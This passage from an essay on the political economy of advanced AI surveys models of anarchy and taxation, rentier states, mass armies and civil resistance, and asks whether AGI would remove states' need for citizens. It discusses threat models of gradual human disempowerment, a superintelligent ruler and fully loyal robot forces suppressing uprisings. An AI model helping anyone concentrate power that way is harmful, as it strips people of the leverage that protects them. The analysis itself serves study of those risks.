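All these cases depend on the weaker side controlling the AI it uses, or at least having a supplier who won't cut it off. If the landlord's company hosts the tenant's AI lawyer, the company could withdraw the service just before the hearing.

### How stable anarchy is

Hirshleifer finds that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low m) and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise anarchy breaks down, either into hierarchy, where someone takes charge, or into a formless state he calls amorphy. A party left with 9% of output might well have less than it needs to survive.

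*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) disputes Hirshleifer's claim that production and fighting can coexist only if m, the decisiveness of conflict, is below 1. Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor, but real armies consist of people who would rather let others do the fighting. When Hausken includes this problem, production and fighting can coexist even if m is above 1. This is less reassuring for armies of machines, because robots that obey every order would not leave the fighting to others.

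The basic model also leaves out law, reputation, alliances and repeated dealings, and these omissions greatly affect its numbers. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that military spending was about 2.3% of world output in 2023. The symmetric formula gives that figure only if m is about 0.02, which would mean that having far more arms than a rival gave almost no advantage. More likely, treaties, alliances, geography and the fear of retaliation keep spending well below what the model predicts. This is some reason for caution about its other results as well.

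Repeated dealings do not always make people more peaceful. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a party that cares a lot about the future may choose to fight now, because winning could permanently weaken its rival, while a settlement would leave both sides paying for arms year after year. Herschel Grossman argues in work on territorial disputes that states can settle peacefully only if both prefer the settlement to war and can believe each other's promises not to attack. A country or company with a temporary lead in AI might find it hard to make such a promise believable, because its rivals would know that it could do better by attacking before they caught up.

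### Property without a state

In many cases, people have respected each other's property and contracts with little help from a government. Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites a large economic literature on these cases, including work by Robert Ellickson, Avner Greif and Peter Leeson.

Ellickson studied ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, for his book *Order without Law* (1991). When cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land, people rarely went to court and often didn't know what the law was. They followed a local rule that the owner of the animals was responsible, and kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom a favour. Someone who ignored the rule faced gossip, and if that didn't work, the neighbours might threaten the cattle. The system worked because these neighbours expected to deal with each other for years and could easily find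 out who had behaved badly. A working state also protected the ranchers' title to the land itself.

In a 1989 paper, Greif described the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who sent goods to agents overseas and couldn't watch what the agents did with them. The merchants shared news by letter, and if an agent cheated one of them, none of the others would hire him. An honest agent could expect years of profitable work, which was worth more than one stolen cargo. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie later disputed this account, arguing that the traders also relied on courts. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the case is weaker evidence for order without a state.

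Both examples involve people of roughly similar power. Leeson studied a more unequal case, precolonial trade in west central Africa, where armed caravans from the coast could easily have robbed the villagers who supplied ivory and rubber. The villagers responded by keeping little worth stealing. They asked for payment before producing the goods, so a caravan that wanted more had to leave its suppliers alive and willing to work. *Cooperation and Conflict* argues that researchers have greatly exaggerated how often different groups fight when no formal authority governs them, and greatly understated how often they deal with each other peacefully.

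The economic historian Douglass North believed that people offered a choice between anarchy and a state, even an exploitative one, have always chosen the state (quoted at the start of Leeson's paper on whether anarchy can be efficient). But many states began with conquest, so it is hard to know how freely people chose. Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020) point out in *Arbitration in Anarchy* that models of private dispute resolution usually start with some strong parties and some weak ones, and rely on third parties to punish cheats over repeated dealings, but do not explain how the strong became strong.

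AGI would strain some of these arrangements. Gossip and boycotts work on people who need their neighbours' goodwill, and the African villagers were safe only because the caravans could not get ivory and rubber without them. A caravan with machines to collect rubber would have had no reason to pay the villagers in advance, or to care whether they went on working.

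## Why rulers protect the property of people they tax

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argued that rulers protect their subjects for much the same reason that the caravans spared the African villagers. His example was China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, including the sizeable force led by White Wolf. Most people in his territory seem to have preferred Feng to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on.

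A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit controls one territory and can come back every year. He collects more in the long run if he takes only part of what people produce, since they then have a reason to work and save. He also gains by stopping other thieves, who would take goods he could have taxed, and by forbidding murder, because he can't tax people who have been killed.

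Olson calls a ruler's stake in society's total output an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third of any increase in income gains from spending on roads as long as each extra dollar raises total income by at least three dollars. He would not build a road that raised total income by only two dollars for each dollar spent, even though society as a whole would be better off with it.

The ranchers Ellickson studied kept order among neighbours without a ruler, but Olson doubts that large groups can do the same. In a society of a million people, anyone who helped keep the peace would bear the full burden of her effort and get about a millionth of the benefit.

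The ruler protects his subjects' property out of self-interest. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle. The ruler raises taxes until any further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less, and he spends the surplus on his own aims. Olson thinks most of the cost of autocrats comes from their appetite for armies, prestige and territory, and only a small part from palaces.

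### How high taxes go

Let H be people's potential output, meaning what they would produce if nobody taxed them. Suppose output falls in proportion to the tax rate t, from H with no tax to nothing at 100%. Revenue is then:

tH(1 − t)

The ruler's revenue is largest at a tax rate of 50%. People then produce half of H, their output without tax, and the ruler and the people each get H/4. The straight-line fall in output is a simplification to keep the arithmetic easy. In one of Olson's own examples, revenue peaks at a rate of one third.

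McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, compare an autocrat with a majority that votes itself money from everyone's taxes. The majority also earns wages and profits, so it loses market income when taxes shrink the economy. If it earns a fraction f of all market income, and f is no more than one half, the straight-line formula gives its best tax rate as:

t = (1 − 2f) / (2 − 2f)

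An autocrat who earns nothing in the market (f = 0) sets the tax rate at 50%. A majority that earns a third of market income prefers 25%, and one that earns half or more takes nothing for itself. McGuire and Olson prove this result more generally. They call a majority with a large enough share of market income a "super-encompassing" interest, and show that it also pays for the ideal level of public goods.

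AGI could reverse this result. If the majority's share of market income fell from 60% to 5%, the formula's best tax rate for it would rise from zero to 47%, close to the autocrat's. Very rich owners might then have almost as much to fear from self-interested voters as from a dictator, though the voters would share the money among themselves.

McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, acknowledges that such models assume a single king who in effect owns the economy and stays in power forever at no cost. They also leave out disagreement within the government and how far ahead the king looks.

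### Rulers who expect to fall

The argument that rulers gain by protecting the property they tax has a serious omission, which is the ruler's time horizon. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any convenient asset that would bring in less tax over that year than it is worth. If an asset worth $100 earns 15% a year, a 50% tax on the earnings brings in $7.50 a year. Ignoring interest, the ruler would need more than 13 years in power before taxing the asset raised more than seizing and selling it. A ruler with a short time horizon also gains by refusing to repay loans and by printing money. In the extreme case, he has the same incentives as a roving bandit.

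An absolute ruler can promise to leave property alone, but no judge can hold him to it. This makes it hard for him to make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Olson thinks that subjects who shout "long live the king" therefore have good reason to mean it. A king with an heir may look further ahead, which could help to explain why hereditary rule was so common. But Olson says there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property.

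AI could lengthen or shorten a ruler's time horizon. Surveillance that prevented coups would let a ruler plan for decades. But a government that expected a rival's AI to overtake its own within a year might seize chips and power stations immediately, even if this scared off investors.

### Bargaining over the cost of war

Olson's ruler sets taxes alone, but many European rulers had to negotiate them. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced this to the cost of war. Rulers needed more cash for armies and fleets than they had, and merchants and bankers could supply it. Merchants and bankers could also hide their money or move it to another city, so a ruler who wanted to keep borrowing had to offer them something in return, such as a say over taxes or courts that would enforce debts.

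The bargain between rulers and the people they taxed depended on what those people had to offer. In the Dutch Republic, rulers worked with the country's many rich merchants to pay for wars. Russia had much less commercial wealth, and its tsars relied on landlords to extract recruits and produce from the peasants. War also led to new kinds of taxes, such as Britain's first income tax, which was introduced in the budget of 1798 during its war with France.

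People can bargain with a ruler for property rights only if they can withhold something the ruler needs. Merchants could do this much more easily than serfs. Russia's serfs had very weak property rights even though they were extremely useful to the state.

### When machines are worth more than taxpayers

Neither Olson nor Tilly had to consider a ruler who could do without people. Suppose a ruler cares only about revenue. He can protect a group of people and tax them, or he can push them aside and give their land and energy to machines. Protecting them costs c, and machines would earn him m from the same land and energy. He protects the people only if:

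H/4 > c + m

The condition is an illustration that uses the straight-line tax formula, and all the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | H | Tax revenue (H/4) | Cost of protection (c) | Machine income (m) | Gain from protecting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 100 | 25 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| AGI makes the land and energy ten times as valuable | 100 | 25 | 1 | 40 | −16 |
| AGI also makes people three times as productive | 300 | 75 | 1 | 40 | 34 |
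| AGI, but land and energy are plentiful | 100 | 25 | 1 | 10 | 14 |

AGI reverses the inequality in the second row. Cheaper policing reduces c from 5 to 1, but even free policing would not change this, because machine income alone exceeds the taxes that people pay. In Restrepo's model, wages hold up after AGI but stop growing with the economy, so H could stay roughly constant while m kept rising.

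Whether m rises depends on how scarce land and energy become. A ruler who can put solar panels in an empty desert has little reason to clear a suburb for them. The ruler could also choose something between full protection and removal, such as leaving people where they are but no longer paying for courts and police in their district.

Owners of AI shares face a problem that workers don't. If a ruler takes a carpenter's whole income, the carpenter stops working. But an AI data centre could keep producing no matter who receives the profits, so a ruler might tax it at nearly 100%, or seize it, without losing much output.

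Today, a government that seized a data centre would lose growth. AI companies need outside investors to fund new data centres and engineers to build them, and both would stay away after a confiscation. If AI systems could design and build their own successors, and their earnings paid for the work, the government could lose investors' confidence without losing growth. Olson's reason for moderate taxes would then be much weaker.

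### What states need from their citizens

States get more than revenue from people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over governments, the economy and culture without any AI system trying to seize power. People exert this influence openly, for example by voting, but they also have it because governments, economies and cultures can't work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to make governments serve their citizens, and that we hardly notice it because it has never been absent.

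Governments now have reason to support education and innovation because skilled workers pay taxes, but that reason would weaken if AI produced most income. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and AI could replace them too.

People also make and apply the law, and officials and judges can use their discretion to soften a harsh rule. If AI systems drafted statutes and decided cases, the law might become so complicated that citizens couldn't use it without an AI of their own. A shareholder with a valid claim might then have no practical way to check whether a court had treated it fairly.

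Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate officials' jobs. AI officials could work around the clock and, if the government controlled them properly, would not take bribes or build power of their own. A country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the result could look good for a while, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections might continue but have less effect on what the government did. In the worst case, the state would come to treat its citizens as a nuisance or a threat.

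Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. The payments would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. This would give the state new leverage over citizens who were losing their leverage over it.

This argument rests on history and on reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much protection people get from paying taxes, serving in the army or staffing the courts. Because states have always needed people in several of these ways at once, it is hard to know how much protection would remain if one of these needs disappeared. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

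### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies with AGI would resemble rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and need little tax from their people. Governments and companies now invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power. Schools, roads and courts that protect property help citizens produce more. If AI did the work instead, such spending would no longer pay for itself.

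Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that this demand is not enough, because somebody has to pay for the school. A government that gets nothing back from educated workers has less reason to fund it, and parents without wages can't afford to.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies grew to levels like those for oil, the curse might be starting.

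Taxes on work could certainly shrink a great deal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. With ε set at 1 for illustration, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when capital gets 40% of income, and less than 5% when capital gets 95%. A government could still tax consumption or profits, but it would have much less to gain from its citizens' work.

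### What oil did to politics

Drago and Laine's comparison depends on whether oil made governments less responsive. The political scientist Michael Ross and others found that authoritarian countries with more oil were less likely to become democracies. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and reward his supporters.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged these findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Countries differ in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain both their oil dependence and their politics. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and used methods that account for differences between countries that don't change over time. They found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been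 unaffected.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data provide little evidence about oil's effect. Andersen and Ross also objected to judging the 53 countries without comparing them with others. Many of the 53 had become more democratic, but countries without much oil had democratised further and faster.

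Andersen and Ross found that from 1940 to 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at almost the same rate as countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person. After 1980, the countries with little or no oil did so at more than twice the rate of the others. With a threshold of $500 per person, their rate was five times as high as that of the others.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the oil fields or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the profits went to the state. The timing fits this explanation, although many other things changed around 1980. The result holds whichever year from 1982 to 1990 is treated as the break. In 2017 the political scientist Ranjit Lall used statistical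 methods to fill gaps in the data and also found that oil harmed democracy only after the nationalisations.

Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found more generally that resource windfalls have no effect on the political system when they occur in democracies.

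In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is rich in minerals but extremely poor. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Drago and Laine also discuss, are a better comparison because each received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014 and had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

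Oman's record also casts doubt on Irwin and colleagues' claim that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts much less threatening. If they are right, a government with AI income might behave more like Equatorial Guinea's than Oman's.

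### How far the comparison goes

Oil seems to have held back democracy once governments collected the profits themselves, which suggests that AI's effect on democracy will depend on whether the income goes to states or stays with private companies. If a country's AI companies book their profits abroad, its government might face a budget crisis and still be unable to ignore its taxpayers.

But these studies mostly measure whether autocracies become democracies. They don't show that oil makes established democracies collapse, or that citizens of oil states lose their homes and savings. An oil-rich autocrat can leave private property alone because he doesn't need the money. The clearest case of expropriation in this history is the seizure of foreign companies' oil fields.

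AI also differs from oil in ways that could make its effects stronger. Oil states still need people to run ministries, guard palaces and keep the pumps working, and AGI could do all of that. Oil fields also run dry, which gives rulers like Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, while AI gives no such reason. But much of the AI industry is in the United States, which had elections and independent courts long before it had AI, so Norway's experience is more relevant to the United States than it would be to a new autocracy.

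### Rulers who want more than revenue

Governments already protect many people who bring in little revenue. Rich democracies enforce pensioners' claims to their houses and savings, even though pensioners often receive more from the state than they pay in. Pensioners vote, many workers have retired parents or expect to retire themselves, and many people think that robbing the old is wrong. A purely financial account of government leaves out all these reasons, only some of which depend on people having jobs.

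Voters can also keep power without supplying most of a government's money. Norwegians kept their votes when their government gained oil revenue. But about 70% of the government's revenue still came from other sources, so Norway is not evidence of how a democracy would fare if its citizens paid almost no tax.

In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits behave like profit-maximising businesses, citing Stalin and Mao. Both ruled for decades and pursued policies that contributed to famines that killed millions of taxpayers. Olson's theory can explain rulers who want armies and prestige, but it less easily explains rulers who destroy the output that would fund those aims.

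Cowen's objection makes the revenue condition a less reliable guide to whether a ruler will protect people's property. A ruler might protect people who bring him no income, out of religious duty, affection or a wish for admirers, or attack people whose taxes would have made him richer. AGI would give him more freedom to do either, because he wouldn't need the population's output to fund his choices. This applies even if the ruler isn't human, as in Henry Thompson's model of a superintelligent ruler.

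### AI companies as the new taxpayers

If AI companies earned most of a country's income, its rulers might have to seek their support, as earlier rulers did with merchants. In Tilly's account, that could make property more secure. A company that wanted secure contracts might insist on independent courts, which could also benefit small shareholders. The company could also bargain for something much narrower, such as a guarantee for its own sites and a veto over new taxes.

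An AI company's bargaining power with a government would depend partly on which assets it could move abroad. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies already reduce their taxes by transferring patents and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. An AI company could do the same with the rights to a model, and might be able to send a copy of the model itself abroad, but it can't easily move a data centre or the power station next to it.

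Oil companies couldn't move their oil fields, but for decades they controlled the ships and the sales network, and host governments accepted terms that left the companies most of the profit. Governments took over once they could sell the oil through their own companies. An AI company would similarly be safer from seizure while its staff knew how to run and improve its systems and the government did not. If the systems could run and improve themselves, a government that seized the data centres and got the systems to accept its orders would no longer need the company.

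## How military technology decides whose consent an enforcer needs

A government that wanted to seize or protect a data centre today would have to send people, who can refuse, desert, do the job badly or ask for something in return. Russia's war in Ukraine shows how expensive soldiers' consent can become. In September 2022 the Russian government announced a call-up of 300,000 men, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. The government then relied mainly on paid volunteers, and by July 2024 the city of Moscow was offering recruits a signing bonus of 1.9 million roubles (about $22,000).

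The cost depends on how many people a ruler needs. Suppose he can spend $10 billion a year on keeping his forces loyal. If he needs a million soldiers and police, he can pay each of them $10,000. If machines do most of the work and he needs only 10,000 technicians, he can pay each of them $1 million and vet them much more carefully. But he also depends more on each one. An army of a million can fight on after a hundred soldiers desert, while a hundred technicians could disable the whole force if nobody else knew how to update its software. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

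### Knights, guns and hired soldiers

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that takes part in, or is needed for, its armed forces. Andreski argued that a high ratio tends to make a society more equal, because rulers who need most men to fight have to grant them privileges and can't easily suppress them. When a few specialists can win wars without mass participation, they can live off everyone else.

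A medieval knight was a specialist who needed a warhorse, armour and years of training, which usually took the income from a lot of land. A recruit could learn to fire a musket in weeks. An essay in UnHerd, which draws on the historian Carroll Quigley, argues that cheap guns therefore shifted political power towards ordinary people, roughly from the American Revolution of 1776 to the end of the Spanish Civil War in 1939. Aircraft, tanks and rockets then shifted it back towards states that could afford specialists.

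The dates are a problem for this account. One objection to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay with a similar argument, was that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, but no wave of democracy followed.

The way rulers recruited their armies may explain much of the delay. According to *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), early recruiters looked for men poor enough to accept very low pay, and officers used severe punishments to stop them deserting. Rulers also hired foreigners, who made up more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Where conscription existed, rich men could usually avoid it, often by paying for a substitute. A subject who refuses to fight has little bargaining power if the ruler can hire someone else. Robots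 would give rulers another way to replace unwilling subjects.

Andreski's ratio counts people without measuring how hard they are to replace. Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* linked democracy in ancient Athens to the city's heavy infantry and the skilled rowers of its warships, because neither group could be easily replaced. The rowers mostly came from the middle and lower classes. On this view, a small group of drone engineers could gain more political power than a large army of untrained peasants.

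### Why armies grew and shrank

Onorato and colleagues tested what made mass armies possible. They collected data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and used the 443 cases in which they had figures for one of these powers in a year when it was at war. Their measure of mobilisation, the size of the armed forces divided by the population, is close to Andreski's ratio. The averages for years at war were:

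| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew for three centuries, but their average share of the population did not rise until the two world wars pushed it up. In 1794, at the height of its revolutionary mobilisation, France had about 732,000 soldiers, or 2.7% of its population. In the First World War it mobilised more than 15%.

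Onorato and colleagues credit the railway with creating the mass army, while many scholars credit the French Revolution, because it gave ordinary men a nation to fight for. Before railways, armies mostly took food from the land they crossed, and Napoleon's troops had to keep moving partly because they would otherwise have starved. Trains could bring in enough food for millions of men in one place, and the telegraph let generals command them.

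The data fit this explanation fairly well. Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and found no significant jump in mobilisation after 1789. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies were about 2 million larger on average and took an extra 2.1% of the population. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or at least 32,000 after allowing for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time.

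Governments that feared war tended to nationalise their railways, and then built fewer new lines than countries that left them in private hands. This is evidence against explaining the pattern by saying that countries built more railways because they wanted big armies. Comparing Britain's army and navy gives another check, because railways help armies much more than navies. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, the number of sailors in the navy grew by a little over 150%, while the army grew by 1,231%.

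After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles were becoming available, mobilisation fell by 2 percentage points, back to roughly its level before the railways. A government that can hit a distant target precisely has less use for a huge army near the front. This part of the evidence is much weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are excluded. Nuclear weapons arrived in the same period and could explain much of the decline.

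Technology seems to have set an upper limit on the size of an army, and politics, including nationalism, influenced how close a government could get to it. Onorato and colleagues use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism. Literacy had no clear effect by itself, but it was associated with larger armies in countries with many railways.

### What mass armies cost the rich

Taxes are a good place to look for evidence that governments had to offer something to the people who fought. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. They found that mobilising for a mass war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote had no such effect. They also found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised inheritance taxes, and little evidence that wider voting rights did.

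The First World War provides the clearest comparison. In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later book, Hemel reports that the average top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised, and from 10% to 17% in countries that did not. The war raised taxes for poorer people too, but by much less. In Britain, between 1913 and 1918, total taxes rose from 5.4% to 9.9% on an income of £100 and from 8.4% to 50.6% on an income of £50,000.

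Scheve and Stasavage think voters wanted compensation for an unfair burden, and believed that if the state conscripted poor men's sons, it should also take rich men's money. Canada fought the early part of the war with volunteers and paid for it with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt. In April 1917 its finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced an income tax bill.

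Hemel suggests a less high-minded explanation, closer to Andreski's idea. Armies badly needed young men, and poorer families had most of them, so those families could demand more in return. But neither account easily explains why the taxes lasted. The top American rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War armistice, then fell to 70% just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. Ordinary people may be able to keep some of their gains for decades after an army stops needing them.

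Governments also had huge war debts to repay, and may have taxed the rich simply because they had the most money. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separates the fairness explanation from the debt explanation by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt, though some lost many more men than others. Tchaouchev matched the home addresses of 839,626 dead British soldiers to the 509 parliamentary constituencies of England and Wales. For every extra percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 points of the vote in the elections from 1918 to 1935. Members of Parliament from places with higher death rates were also more likely to support progressive taxes in 424 votes on tax laws. This pattern held in all parties and was strongest among Conservatives.

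Tchaouchev does not rule out that debt also mattered. Another study found that heavy losses in Germany were associated with more votes for the extreme right, so such losses do not always help the left. The British result is also about how people voted after the war, which is different from soldiers threatening not to fight.

Owners of capital also kept some bargaining power. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that countries raised taxes on the rich much less if war had severely damaged their factories and other capital, because they needed investment to rebuild.

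Mass armies thus led to higher taxes on very rich owners. If automated armies remove the pressure for those taxes, large fortunes might be taxed less, as long as whoever commands the machines leaves those fortunes alone. People without capital would then need transfers funded by taxes on capital just as one of the historical reasons for such taxes disappeared.

### Conscripts without votes, and votes without conscripts

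Many dictatorships have conscripted millions of people without giving them much say. In the data from Onorato and colleagues, Russia has conscription from 1721 to 2000, under both tsars and communists, and China has it from 1953 to 2000. In the 1930s, Stalin's government took Soviet peasants' land while drafting their sons, so a high participation ratio did not protect their farms.

Scheve and Stasavage's tax figures also suggest that elections affect what soldiers' families get. In the analysis comparing each country with itself over time, a mass war raised the top tax rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and about 1 point in others. In their other analysis, the gap was much smaller (16 points against 11) and could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out communist states, which took most private wealth outright and had little need for a high top tax rate.

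A dictator has several ways to avoid making concessions in return for soldiers' consent. He can use a small, well-treated force to punish deserters from a large, badly treated one, so that only the small force has to be willing. He can also change what people want. In a model by the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, which Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) summarises, rulers who needed mass armies provided more public services and took less for themselves, but they also tried to make the population feel like one nation. A soldier who believes in the nation may fight even if he has no vote and the rich are not taxed.

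Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States did so in 1973, and both kept free elections and working courts for property owners. This is good evidence that a democracy can last at least half a century without a mass army. It is weaker evidence about democracy after AGI, because both governments still needed volunteers to fight, police to keep order and workers to pay taxes. Voting rights may also rest partly on the threat of revolt, which depends on the forces a government can use at home.

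### Soldiers and police at home

The studies of mass armies provide little evidence about the use of force at home. Onorato and colleagues leave police out of their figures. A ruler needs far fewer people to break up a protest than to fight a world war, but he may be asking them to hurt their neighbours. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old solution of recruiting enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they police.

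In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them. The tsar abdicated within days, although he had millions of men under arms. But one refusal changes little when a government can find others to do the same job. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

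In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to overthrow a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number and variety of people who join a peaceful movement. Soldiers and police are more likely to have friends and relatives in a large crowd, and if the crowd is peaceful, they are less likely to fear for their own lives if they stop obeying. Campaigns did much better when members of the security forces changed sides.

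That last finding probably overstates how much defections cause success, because soldiers also desert a government when they expect it to fall. But the Petrograd crowds probably could not have won if the garrison had kept shooting.

Robots could take away this way of winning. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them, and argues that completely loyal police and soldiers made of drones and robots could suppress an uprising. Protesters could not appeal to the machines' conscience or have relatives among them. No government has yet tested such a force against a mass uprising.

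The UnHerd essay argues that governments became safe from revolt much earlier. It claims that no popular revolt since the Second World War has fought a pitched battle against even a third-rate army. This is an overstatement, since Vietnamese rebels defeated the French army at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, with Chinese help. The essay is more convincing about the communist governments that fell from 1989 to 1991, which had the weapons to stay in power but lacked the will to use them. Better weapons had not made these governments safe, because people still had to decide to fire.

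### Catching protests early

A government that can prevent protests with facial recognition doesn't have to rely on soldiers being willing to fire on protesters. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of Chinese local governments' purchases with data on protests and other unrest since the early 2010s. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and places that had bought more of it then had less unrest.

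Places might buy cameras just as a wave of protest is ending anyway, so a fall in protests after a purchase wouldn't show that the cameras caused it. The economists therefore used the weather, which local officials can't control. People protest more in good weather, but the economists found that this increase was smaller in places that had bought a lot of facial recognition, as expected if the technology works. The companies that won these contracts also went on to develop more new software, for both private customers and the government.

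This study is best read as a baseline, because facial recognition is far less capable than AI that could read everyone's messages and work out who was organising a strike. The study also can't show whether people became more content or more afraid. In a later working paper, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of unrest at home.

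Cameras reduce the number of police a government needs, but people still have to make the arrests. American border surveillance towers use radar and cameras to find people crossing, and software distinguishes them from animals and vehicles. Human agents then drive out to stop the people crossing.

Police have used armed robots only rarely. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb on a remote-controlled robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after public protest. People gave the order and steered the robot in Dallas, and they would have done the same in San Francisco.

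### Weapons that save soldiers and weapons that need none

Machines have taken over more of soldiers' work at the front in Ukraine than in any other war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60% to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment. Many of these drones are cheap, and a pilot flies them into a target using video from an onboard camera.

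A pilot several kilometres from the front is much safer than a soldier in a trench, but he is still a soldier. He usually works with others who find targets, prepare explosives and repair equipment. Watling and Reynolds reported that 60% to 80% of these Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets, so crews must launch several for each hit. Russian jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. Makers on both sides have responded with software that can steer the last part of the flight after a person has picked the target, and with drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable.

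In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with only drones and ground robots. Some of the robots carried machine guns, and others laid or cleared mines. People controlled them from a distance. Ground robots have more often done the dangerous work of carrying supplies forward and wounded soldiers back.

Drones did not end Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. In April 2024, when they were already central to the fighting, the government lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. Infantry still had to occupy trenches and buildings, and the new drone units needed people too. These figures are from 2024 and early 2025 and are a poor guide to how much human labour the newest systems need, because both armies change their equipment every few months.

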